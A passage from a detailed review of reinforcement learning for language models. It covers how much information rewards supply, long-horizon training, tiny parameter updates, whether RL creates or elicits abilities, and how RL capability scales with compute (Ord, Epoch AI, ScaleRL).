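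More chips allow more episodes per update. This averages out luck, so each update depends less on accidents in a few attempts. It also makes rare successes easier to find. At a pass rate of 0.001, all the attempts in a group of 16 nearly always fail, while a group of 4,096 contains at least one success 98% of the time. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, a larger batch raised the estimated maximum pass rate from 0.610 to 0.645, although the model needed about four times as much compute to achieve half of its gains.

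A thousand times more chips won't make a ten-hour attempt finish in 36 seconds. A model often needs to master one skill before it can make a useful attempt at the next, which takes successive rounds of training. A larger batch can't replace these rounds, because every attempt in a batch comes from a model that hasn't yet learned from the others.

Faster chips shorten episodes when the model's own writing takes up most of the time. In many long tasks it doesn't, because the model may have to wait for a web page to load, a program to compile or an experiment to finish. Patel and Kourabi point out that slow responses from the environment can take up much of an episode, and that computer-use tasks often last several hours. Asynchronous training also needs care, because quick attempts finish first, and a program that learns from whatever has arrived may favour quick methods over better, slower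 ones.

### Can a model learn to run month-long projects?

Steve Newman's example of a month-long project that yields a single bit of information comes from *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 post on the blog Second Thoughts. In it, he argued that developers could train models by trial and error because most of the tasks took only seconds or minutes.

Taken literally, the figure of one bit a month overstates the problem, because a developer could run 10,000 month-long projects in parallel and collect up to 10,000 bits at the end of the month, although at enormous cost. The number of successive rounds is harder to increase, since only three month-long rounds fit into 90 days.

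A model may also need less than a month to do a month of human work. Ord guesses that o3 uses a million tokens on work that takes a person an hour and a half. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the human time, a working month of 167 hours would take about 110 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, the model would finish in 13 days of continuous writing, so six or seven rounds would fit into the run. This extrapolation is shaky, though. METR (2026) warns against reading much into time horizons of months or years, partly because its test tasks are self-contained, while most months-long work people do involves collaboration. When a project depends on replies from colleagues or customers, a faster model still has to wait for them.

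One response is to split long projects into short tasks. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggested that a coordinating program should be able to divide a project of any length into pieces that a model can manage, and guessed that most tasks would divide into eight-hour pieces. A programmer who finishes one part of a project understands the rest better, and Newman thinks this important benefit is lost when a separate agent does each subtask and then forgets everything. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a partial answer, suggesting that AI agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more thorough notes than human teams do, so they could pass on more of what they learn.

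Splitting a long project into pieces may help get it done, but it speeds up training only if the developer can judge each piece separately. If the only test is whether the finished product works, the reward for the first day's work on a month-long project still arrives at the end of the month.

Developers can also save the state of a project partway through and start new episodes from there. If they save a ten-hour task after nine hours, the model can practise the last hour many times, and each attempt takes only an hour. This works well for software, where developers can copy the files and the model's notes exactly, but not for a negotiation or a living cell culture. Practising the ending also teaches the model little about decisions in the first nine hours, and the saved states become less relevant as training changes how the model would handle those hours. *KLong* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026)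 uses a related idea before RL begins. It cuts records of very long tasks into pieces for the model to imitate, and then applies RL in progressive stages.

Developers can also make the environment faster. Patel and Kourabi expect heavy spending on simulations that stand in for physical equipment, because there is a limit to how fast biological and industrial processes can run. But a simulation is useful only where it is accurate, and for new science nobody may know enough to build an accurate one.

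Training would take the least time and compute if skills learned on short tasks carried over to long ones. In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Newman quotes an unpublished forecast that they will, on the grounds that a model that can plan, divide up work and correct its own mistakes will get through longer and longer tasks by applying the same skills repeatedly. He disagrees, based on two projects of his own. He and two friends built the first version of what became Google Docs in four months, fixing problems as they came up. His next company, Scalyr, took dozens of engineers ten years, and he says the habits that worked on the first project would often have got in the way on the second. For instance, the engineers had to learn to spot patterns in a month of faults and find one change that would prevent them all.

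Two projects run by people are weak evidence about how AI models learn, and the forecast Newman quotes is an intuition rather than a measurement. Lambert's Interconnects post *What comes next with reinforcement learning* treats RL on very long episodes as a different problem from adding more data and more domains to today's methods, and connects it with models that keep learning while in use. If Newman is right, models can get most of their practice from shorter tasks but will still need some full-length projects to learn the skills that only those projects require.

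## What a model can learn from so few bits

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's pass rate on AIME problems rose by 62 percentage points during RL, even though the rewards amounted to less than a megabyte. One explanation is that the base model already had most of the necessary capabilities, so RL only had to change it slightly. Researchers have tested this by limiting how much of the model RL can change and measuring how much of the gain remains.

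### Training a small add-on to a frozen model

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes these and trains a small add-on. In place of each matrix W, the model uses

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices that training can change. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At LoRA's smallest setting, rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so together they hold only 8,192. Multiplying them gives a correction as large as W, but a very simple one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Higher ranks add several such corrections together.

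In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA with full training, which can change every parameter. They found that under RL, even rank 1 reached the same peak score as full training. The main experiments trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, MATH and the easier GSM8K. The team avoided Alibaba's Qwen models in these experiments because Qwen's pretraining had included material that improves maths, which makes it harder to tell what RL adds. In a larger run that did use a Qwen model, training progressed almost identically at every rank.

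In supervised training, by contrast, where a model imitates worked answers, low-rank add-ons kept up with full training at first and then fell behind, probably because they ran out of capacity to store what they were learning. The lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind.

Schulman and colleagues had expected RL to need less capacity. In the MATH experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, so pass-or-fail marks could supply at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 add-on had about 3 million parameters. Earlier work suggests that a network can store about two bits per parameter, so the add-on could hold about 6 million bits.

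The same limit applies to full training. Suppose somebody has the original model, the training program, the questions and the random numbers that the program used to generate the attempts. To rebuild the trained model exactly, they need only the list of marks, which fits into 40 kilobytes. Full training may have changed all 8 billion parameters, but the changes can't contain more information about the right answers than the marks did.

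This fits the bit count without testing it very hard, because even the smallest add-on had about 20 times the room it needed.

### How small can the update be?

Morris and colleagues looked for the point at which a model has too few trainable numbers for RL to work well. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains only a handful of numbers. Each one sets the strength of a fixed, random pattern of changes to the model's weights, and many weight matrices can share the same numbers.

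Training 13 parameters (26 bytes) with RL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training reached only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

The team also trained on 8,523 of the hardest MATH problems and tested the models on six maths test sets, including the 2024 AIME. The table shows the results for two Qwen models of the same size, one general and one that its developer had specialised for maths.

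| Parameters trained | General model, average of six tests | General model, AIME | Maths model, average of six tests | Maths model, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 3.3% | 37.2% | 13.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% | 16.0% | not reported | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2% | 16.7% | 43.7% | 20.0% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 16.7% | 52.8% | 26.7% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 16.7% | 55.0% | 30.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 20.0% | 59.5% | 40.0% |

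Training just 13 parameters gave the general model two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 gave it 87%. The maths model needed more parameters, getting 70% of the gain with 392. Its AIME score was still improving at the largest sizes, but AIME scores are noisy because each problem is worth 3.3 points.

As model size grew, the number of updated parameters needed to reach 95% of the best score fell in absolute terms, not just as a share of the model. This makes more sense if the knowledge is already in the model and RL mainly changes how the model uses it. If RL were teaching arithmetic or algebra from scratch, it should need about the same number of parameters in any model. Morris and colleagues suggest that updating a few parameters may be enough to make a model write longer solutions, which by itself improves maths scores a good deal.

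The 13-parameter result has several limitations. All the tests were in maths. Before training, the same general model scores 76% on GSM8K in one part of the paper and 88% in another, so some of the rise to 91% may have come from learning to present answers in the expected form. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. The supervised runs used solutions that the model had not written, so they differed from RL in the source of the text as well as the kind of signal.

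### A guarantee for new problems

An update of a few hundred bytes has no room to memorise hundreds of thousands of answers. If it raises the score on that many training problems, it must have captured something that applies to other problems of the same kind. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned this into a guarantee. Leaving out some smaller terms, a model's accuracy on new problems from the same source is very likely to be at least

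accuracy on the training problems − √(C ln 2 / 2m),

where C is the size of the compressed update in bits and m is the number of training problems. Their maths update took 7,726 bits, and there were 456,285 training problems, so the deduction is 7.7 percentage points. An update of two megabytes would give a deduction of about 350 points, and the guarantee would be worthless. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), an account of the same work, estimates that a useful guarantee requires an update of a few kilobytes, over 500 times smaller than a rank-1 add-on for a model of this size.

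Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The compressed updates took up 3,426 to 7,987 bits, all under one kilobyte, and models using them kept 84 to 97% of the uncompressed models' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy, after all deductions, was 9 to 51 points above the base model's score.

The team found these tiny updates by first training a much larger add-on with RL, then training a tiny one to imitate it with feedback on every token. When they applied RL directly to the tiny add-on, rewards were about 10% lower after the same number of steps. The RL stage used 102,400 episodes, so its marks could supply at most 102,400 bits, and describing the finished update took less than a tenth of that. Most of the information in the marks seems to have gone into finding the right update.

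### Few bits, all about the task

In July 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed an explanation for why a model can learn so much from so few bits. Millidge had at first accepted Ord's reasoning but couldn't reconcile it with how quickly RL works. RL can noticeably improve a model in as few as ten updates, whereas ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing.

Millidge argues that the two kinds of training supply information about different things. Most of the bits in a page of a maths textbook concern its wording, notation and layout. Learning to predict them makes the model better at predicting textbooks, but only a few of them help it solve problems. If solving problems is the only goal, the rest are noise, and the changes they cause in the model can outweigh the useful ones. A pass-or-fail mark is a single bit, but it records only whether the model succeeded, so RL can make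 small, precisely targeted changes to a strong model.

A similar thing happens late in pretraining, when developers reduce the size of each update. The noise falls and the model improves quickly on every kind of text, whereas RL concentrates the improvement on the tasks that earn rewards. Millidge thinks this concentration is also why RL produces models with such uneven abilities.

As evidence, Millidge points to rejection fine-tuning, a simpler way of using rewards. The model attempts some tasks, the program throws away the failures, and the model then imitates its successes token by token. Millidge argues that if bits per token were what counted, this method should be far better than RL because the model learns from every token, but in practice it does worse.

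The result is real, but counting bits properly gives no reason to expect rejection fine-tuning to outperform RL, because all the new information in rejection fine-tuning is in the marks, and RL has the same marks.

A small experiment at University College London shows more clearly why it loses. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of letters. One rule might let the model replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it was rewarded only for ending on the right one. Because the researchers had written the rules, they could check every step the model took.

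Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first and then levelled off. RL started more slowly but overtook it and kept improving, with the largest lead on the hardest problems. The model tried shortcuts under both methods, but under rejection fine-tuning most of them were invalid. A lucky attempt can contain an invalid step and still end on the right letter, and a model that imitates the whole attempt copies that step.

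RL compares successes with failures on the same problem. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and a bad shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures. Under DeepSeek's group scoring, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the 11 attempts containing the shortcut total about −1.8, and the update makes the shortcut less likely. Rejection fine-tuning would instead train the model to copy the two successes that contain the shortcut.

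This experiment supports Millidge's view that a signal about success is especially useful, but it indicates that the advantage comes from the failures, not from an absence of distracting bits. Zhu and colleagues give better evidence about distracting bits. In their work, the tiny add-on learned more per step when a trained model gave feedback on every token than when it got only pass-or-fail marks, so many bits help when they are about the task. Learning slows when bits are scarce, as in RL, or when too few of them are relevant, as in pretraining.

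### Why the model has to succeed sometimes

A precise update helps only if the model is already close to the behavior it needs to learn. Thinking Machines notes that a model that never earns a reward learns nothing. Millidge argues more broadly that RL can teach behavior that is a few bits away from the base model, but can't teach a language from scratch.

The problem is worst for arbitrary facts, because a model can only guess at them, as in Dwarkesh Patel's example of finding one token among 100,000. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a small-scale test in which a simple neural network had to memorise one value out of N. When the network was shown the answer, it needed two episodes regardless of N. When it was told only whether its guess was right, it needed 19 episodes for N = 10, 129 for N = 100 and 599 for N = 500.

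RL systems that learned Atari games from scratch had to get everything they knew from rewards, and they needed enormous amounts of play. Language models skip most of that because pretraining has already taught them what a sensible attempt looks like. For tasks that are rare in ordinary text, developers often train the model on similar material before starting RL, so that it can already succeed some of the time.

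A model can still end up very different from how it started, because each round of RL changes which tasks are within reach. A model that cannot solve a problem at first may occasionally solve it after practising easier ones. The dispute over whether RL creates abilities or only brings out existing ones is mainly about how far this can go.

### Does RL create abilities or bring them out?

Researchers usually test whether RL teaches a model something new by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If RL does teach something new, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve even in hundreds of attempts.

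Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RL models could solve few problems that their base models couldn't. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when given hundreds of attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) extended the test to 20 published RL models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All were trained from models that could already reason at length, a case that Yue and colleagues had left open.

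Yang divides each model's improvement into three parts. Finishing means giving an answer before the token limit, reliability means being right more often once finished, and reach means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight finished attempts. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change was in finishing. Much of that change was on problems the starting models could already solve with more tokens. On the problems where RL helped most at the 4,000-token limit, the RL models scored 0.68 and the starting models 0.44, but the starting models scored 0.80 with 64,000 tokens. Where the starting models already had enough tokens, the gain was mostly in reliability.

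Reach added at most 2.1 points on each of the four sets of physics and maths problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved. About five of these successes held up when Yang sampled new attempts or read the solutions.

Other experiments show that changing a small share of a model's tokens can reproduce most of the gain from RL. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised the pass rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but used the RL model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of tokens, or roughly 250 in a typical solution, and raised the pass rate to 18.4%, about nine tenths of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the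 RL model always did, raised its pass rate to 13.2%.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even stronger effect: fixing the first two tokens brought a base model close to its RL-trained counterpart. These openings seem to work because they tend to appear with careful reasoning in the training text.

But inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit of the other replacements. A method that makes the base model favour the solutions it already gives high probability did not reproduce it either, and gave no consistent gain on the AIME. RL had taught the model which choice to make at particular points in particular problems. That may not be much information, but the base model couldn't supply it unaided.

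The best evidence for new abilities comes from Abdulsalam and colleagues, because they knew exactly what their model had seen in pretraining. They set problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the token limit, so the model needed shortcuts that it had never been shown. For example, the rules "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a" combine into a shortcut that replaces "bae" with "a" in one step. Even with 1,024 attempts at each problem, the pretrained model solved only 17.5% of the 80 test problems and none in the two hardest groups. After RL, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts by finding valid shortcuts and reusing them.

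The result also held for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had to simplify logic circuits. After RL, the model found solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 before, and it could apply its shortcuts to new variables.

These findings are compatible if RL builds new abilities by making a model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a billion attempts, too rarely to show up in any practical test. If practice on shorter problems raises its reliability to 95% a step, it will solve the long one 21% of the time.

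On this view, a study's findings depend on which problems it uses. If the base model can already solve most of them in eight attempts, RL can do little except make it more reliable. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that a base model given 64 attempts at each problem could solve all 29 of the GSM8K problems that RL had fixed, but those are school word problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that RL sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its competence.

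It is less clear how often this happens outside specially designed tasks. The ProRL experiments of 2025 seemed to show that very long RL runs let a model solve problems it could not solve before. Yang's sample included a later model from that project. On physics, at the token limit used in its training, that model's whole gain came from finishing its answers within the limit. However, none of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters or nearly as much RL compute as leading developers now use. If abilities build on one another over many rounds, short runs on small models would tend to miss them.

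### Does a low yield make models narrower?

Ord has another explanation for RL's success. He suspects that its low information yield limits a model's breadth more than its depth. DeepMind's agents for Go and Atari games showed that RL can take a system far beyond human level at a single task, but what they learned did not carry over to other tasks. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and an agent that was superhuman at Go couldn't play noughts and crosses.

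Pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once, including many developers never thought about. So when a new model did better on a test, it had usually improved at many other things too. Ord expects this link to weaken as RL takes up more of training, making a high score on a targeted test weaker evidence of what else the model can do.

Several recent studies have trained models by RL in one field and tested them in others. Skills carry over to closely related fields. All 20 models Yang examined had trained on competition maths. Among those whose developers stated the mix of training data, all but one had at most about 1% physics. Sixteen models had started from a base that nearly always finished within the token limit, and all 16 became more reliable at physics, by about 3 points on average.

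Zhu and colleagues tested each of their four specialised models on the other three fields. In nine of the twelve combinations, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's score. Maths was the most useful field to train on and raised the general knowledge score by 25.9 points, whereas training on database queries lowered the maths score by 4 points.

*When Domains Interact* (2026) found instead that RL in any of four fields raised a base model's maths score by about 20 points, but its scores on logic and puzzles hardly moved unless it trained on those. The maths results may differ because of the base models, or because Zhu and colleagues used tiny updates. A gain of 20 points from training on other subjects suggests that the model had already learned the maths and needed little training to use it. If so, some of the apparent breadth of RL comes from pretraining.

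The effects of RL on tasks other than the one trained are hard to predict. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3 and Gemma-3 received the same RL training in maths. Both got better at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that learned to study maths textbooks improved by about 2 points on tests of searching and of learning from long documents, but got worse at carrying out set procedures.

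Games come closest to Ord's Atari example. *Gym-V* (2026) trained models on visual puzzles and games. In games that take many turns, models improved mainly at the game they had practised. Practice at FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, made a model worse at the number puzzle 2048. A default strategy that works in one game can fail in another. On single-turn puzzles, training on a broad range helped models with other kinds of puzzle, while narrow training made them worse at those.

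The choice of reward matters too. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that RL on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the answers, improved maths and code nearly as much as RL on maths problems did. RL on maths problems did not improve chat nearly as much as RL on chat requests did, and automatic checks helped much less with open-ended writing.

These studies support Ord's prediction that RL brings fewer unplanned gains than pretraining did, but they give less support to his explanation that a shortage of bits makes models narrow. That explanation implies that supervised training, which supplies far more bits per token, should preserve breadth better than RL when both use the same narrow subject, but it preserves breadth less well. In *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025), models trained only on maths lost more of their other skills under supervised training than under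 RL, although RL's gains outside maths were also limited. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, supervised training made Gemma-3 worse at every kind of task outside the training subject.

A simpler explanation is that models improve at whatever they practise and at closely related things. Millidge makes this point about pretraining, which he thinks only seems to generalise far because ordinary text covers so many subjects. If so, a developer could make RL broader by adding more kinds of task, as the puzzle results in *Gym-V* suggest. The low yield would still matter, because text on thousands of subjects already exists, while every new kind of RL task needs its own problems, a way of marking them and many long episodes.

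## How much capability more reinforcement learning compute buys

Small experiments show that RL can teach a model a lot with few bits, but they don't measure how much better a leading model gets when its developer multiplies RL compute by ten. Companies rarely publish that figure. Ord estimated it from a few charts that OpenAI released with its reasoning models.

### What OpenAI's charts show

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included a chart with two panels. The left panel plots the model's score on AIME problems against RL compute, and the right panel plots it against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a range of about 100 times.

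The points in each panel lie close to a straight line. Ord reads the score as rising from about 33% to 66% with RL compute and from about 20% to 80% with inference compute, and treats the RL line as half as steep. An equal gain from RL therefore requires moving twice as far along the logarithmic compute axis, which means squaring the factor by which compute is multiplied. So if 100 times the inference compute raises the score from 20% to 80%, the same gain takes 100², or 10,000, times the RL compute.

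By these readings, the RL gain is slightly more than half the inference gain (33 points against 60, or 55%). At that rate, RL compute would have to increase 4,300-fold to raise the score by 60 points. But a score can't keep rising in a straight line towards 100%, so it is fairer to compare the odds of success (successes per failure). Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds 16-fold, from 0.25 to 4. Each tenfold increase in inference compute multiplied the odds by four, while each tenfold increase in RL compute only doubled them. RL would therefore need four tenfold increases to raise the odds 16-fold, which again gives 10,000.

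OpenAI's launch video for o3, from April 2025, showed a longer curve, covering a thousandfold increase in RL compute for o1 and a further tenfold increase for o3. Ord reads the scores as rising from about 26% to 88% over the whole range, on a slightly different version of the AIME test. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, so going from 20% to 80% would take about 4,400 times the compute. Both charts imply that this improvement takes thousands of times more compute, though not exactly 10,000 times.

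Ord also compares finished models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens. This fits his rule that ten times the RL compute improves performance about as much as three times the inference compute. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens to match it on SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. That would also fit if GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, but OpenAI has not published the figure, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. Each new model also had other improvements, which may explain some of the reduction in tokens.

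The evidence on inference compute is broader. Ord finds about the same slope for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another AIME test, and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. He notes that some models level off below 80% or improve more slowly.

Comparing the two kinds of compute is complicated because RL is what makes long reasoning useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, used about 30 times as many tokens as Claude 3.6 Sonnet, the earlier model that Anthropic probably built it from. Ord attributes most of the improvement to the extra tokens and a smaller part to better use of each token. One reader objected that the main purpose of RL is to raise the level at which further reasoning stops helping. If the older model could not solve a task with any amount of reasoning, more inference compute cannot replace the RL. Ord agrees that RL has this effect, but he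 is concerned that the developer then has to pay for the longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

### From a maths score to a GPT-sized step

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord asks how much RL compute would improve a model as much as the step from one GPT generation to the next did. His answer, a millionfold increase, combines three estimates:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before.
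2. A hundredfold increase in training compute is worth about a thousandfold increase in inference compute. Ord takes this from Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI.
3. RL compute has to grow by the square of the factor for inference compute, as in the o1 chart, and 1,000² is 1,000,000.

The calculation also assumes that the slope measured on a maths competition applies to the wide range of abilities that improved between GPT generations. It further assumes that the line stays straight over six tenfold increases in compute, although OpenAI's longest chart covers four.

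Small errors in these estimates have large effects because they change the exponent. If RL compute had to grow with an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, the required increase would fall from 1,000,000-fold to about 32,000-fold. If a hundredfold increase in inference compute were worth as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, it would fall to 10,000-fold. Ord calls the 1,000,000 figure an educated guess. It supports the view that RL has returned less per tenfold increase than pretraining did, but it is too uncertain to show how much less, even to within a factor of a hundred.

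### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with Ord that longer reasoning is often a more efficient use of compute than more RL, at least on tasks the model can already solve that way. But it disputes how much anyone can conclude from the charts, because the slopes come from few points, OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, and the results may depend on training details that outsiders don't know.

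The complaint about the unlabelled axes is only partly right. Ord first made the argument in October 2025 in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, where he inferred the hundredfold range of compute from those axes. His November paper confirms the range by reproducing a version of the o1 chart that OpenAI had published with relative compute marked. The absolute amounts are still missing, but a slope on a logarithmic axis doesn't depend on them. The better objections are that there are few data points and that nearly all of them come from one company and one kind of test.

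Epoch AI's more important argument is that better algorithms can make the line steeper. It cites an experiment by Khatri and colleagues in which models trained with their own recipe, ScaleRL, improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as models trained with DeepSeek's group-scoring method. Epoch AI also suggests that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, when RL was still a small part of the cost of training. Better and more varied tasks have probably made the line steeper since then.

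If the slope were twice as steep, a tenfold increase in RL compute would raise capability as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, and a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 times the RL compute instead of 1,000,000. But Epoch AI acknowledges that the experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, and it offers no measured slope for a newer leading model. Its reply is a good reason to doubt that 10,000 is a constant of RL, though it isn't evidence for any particular lower number.

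### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues, mostly at Meta and several universities, had set out to make RL as predictable as pretraining. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem, most of it training a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with verifiable answers. They held back 1,000 of the roughly 53,000 problems, and after every 100 updates the model attempted each of these 16 times. The average pass rate followed the curve

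R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B),

where C is the compute spent so far and R is the pass rate at that point. The other four quantities stay fixed for a given run:

- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, A − R₀.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

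In the standard ScaleRL run, A was 0.610, C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. The fitted curve reaches half of the possible gain at C_mid, 79% at twice that compute and 99% at ten times. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then flattening.

Pretraining researchers usually fit a power law, in which the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in compute. Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the first half of their largest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours. The power law predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when they started the fit at 1,500 GPU-hours and 0.74 when they started it at 5,000. The S-curve predicted 0.645 both times, and the real run levelled off near 0.65.

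According to the curve fitted to that run, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by the end, at 100,000. Increasing compute tenfold, to a million GPU-hours, would have added at most 1.5 percentage points.

The ScaleRL runs rose much faster than o1 and then leveled off, while OpenAI's line kept rising slowly over a 10,000-fold range of compute. On the S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by 10^B, which is about 80 in the standard run. If o1's score could range from 0 to 100%, a doubling of its odds per tenfold increase would correspond to a B of only 0.3.

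Khatri and colleagues' S-curves and Ord's slope could both be right if OpenAI kept raising the ceiling. Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the set of problems fixed within each run, so more compute meant more passes over the same problems. A company that keeps adding harder problems, allowing longer answers and fixing its algorithms moves from one S-curve to the next, and together the curves could look like a long line with a gentle slope. OpenAI has not described its training in enough detail to check this. If this explanation is right, Ord's slope measures the combined effect of more compute and these other improvements, and compute alone would have raised capability less.

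### What raises the ceiling and what only saves time

Distinguishing A from the other parameters matters to developers because a recipe that looks best after a short run can have a lower ceiling. The table gives the fitted values for several variations on ScaleRL. The last column, calculated from B, shows the factor by which compute must grow for the model to go from 10% to 90% of its possible gain.

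| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A | Growth in compute from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 8 billion parameters, batch of 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 | 10 times |
| Longer reasoning allowed, up to 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 | 10 times |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 | 13 times |
| Larger model, Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 | 14 times |
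| Maths and code together, maths score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 | 9 times |
| Maths and code together, code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 | 56 times |

Using a larger model raised the performance ceiling most. Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token and has many more in total, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth of the RL compute that model used. That advantage comes from pretraining, so some of RL's apparent limit is due to the model it starts from.

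Longer reasoning raised the performance ceiling as much as the larger batch did, and it also made early training much less efficient. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the model needed over four times more compute to reach half of its total gain than with the shorter limit. A developer who stopped both runs early would have chosen the shorter limit and ended up with the worse model.

Two technical choices, the formula that turns rewards into updates and the numerical precision, had large effects when the team tested them separately. Replacing the widely used DAPO formula with either of two newer ones, CISPO or GSPO, raised the ceiling substantially. Training and generation use different software, which computes slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's final layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

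Other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling. These included how the program averages over tokens and attempts, how it scales the scores, and whether it stops training on problems the model has already mastered. Varying the number of attempts per problem from 8 to 32, with the same total batch size, made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the choice of method for handling outdated attempts in asynchronous training affects the performance ceiling. The abstract lists this choice among those that mostly affect efficiency, but according to an appendix it is one of the very few that affect the ceiling. The main results fit the abstract better, since the two methods tested had similar ceilings.

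The team then took the complete recipe and reversed one choice at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all the ceilings were within 0.02 of each other, which is about how much they vary between two runs of the same recipe. Even going back to DAPO hardly changed the ceiling, though it made the model slower to improve. The good choices seem to protect against overlapping problems, so a recipe with most of them can do without any single one. This was not always true on the larger model, where removing the extra precision made the results worse.

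These results support Epoch AI's claim that algorithms matter, but they also suggest a limit to how much better algorithms can help. Fixing a bad recipe can raise the ceiling by 9 points, while most changes to a good recipe save compute without raising it. The larger gains then come from a better base model, longer episodes and larger batches, all of which require more compute.

### How well small runs predict large ones

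Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the results up to 45,000. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of shorter runs also predicted the results up to 16,000. When the team trained the standard recipe three times, the estimated ceiling varied by no more than 0.015 either way.

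These forecasts help a developer who wants to abandon an unpromising run early, but they reach only two or three times as far as the data, while Ord's argument concerns increases of 10,000 and 1,000,000 times. Each forecast also continues the same run. The curve for a batch of 768 has a ceiling of 0.610, so it would have been wrong for a batch of 2,048. A developer would need a rule for how A, B and C_mid change with the model, batch and length limit to predict a much larger run where those settings differ. Khatri and colleagues leave that rule to future work.

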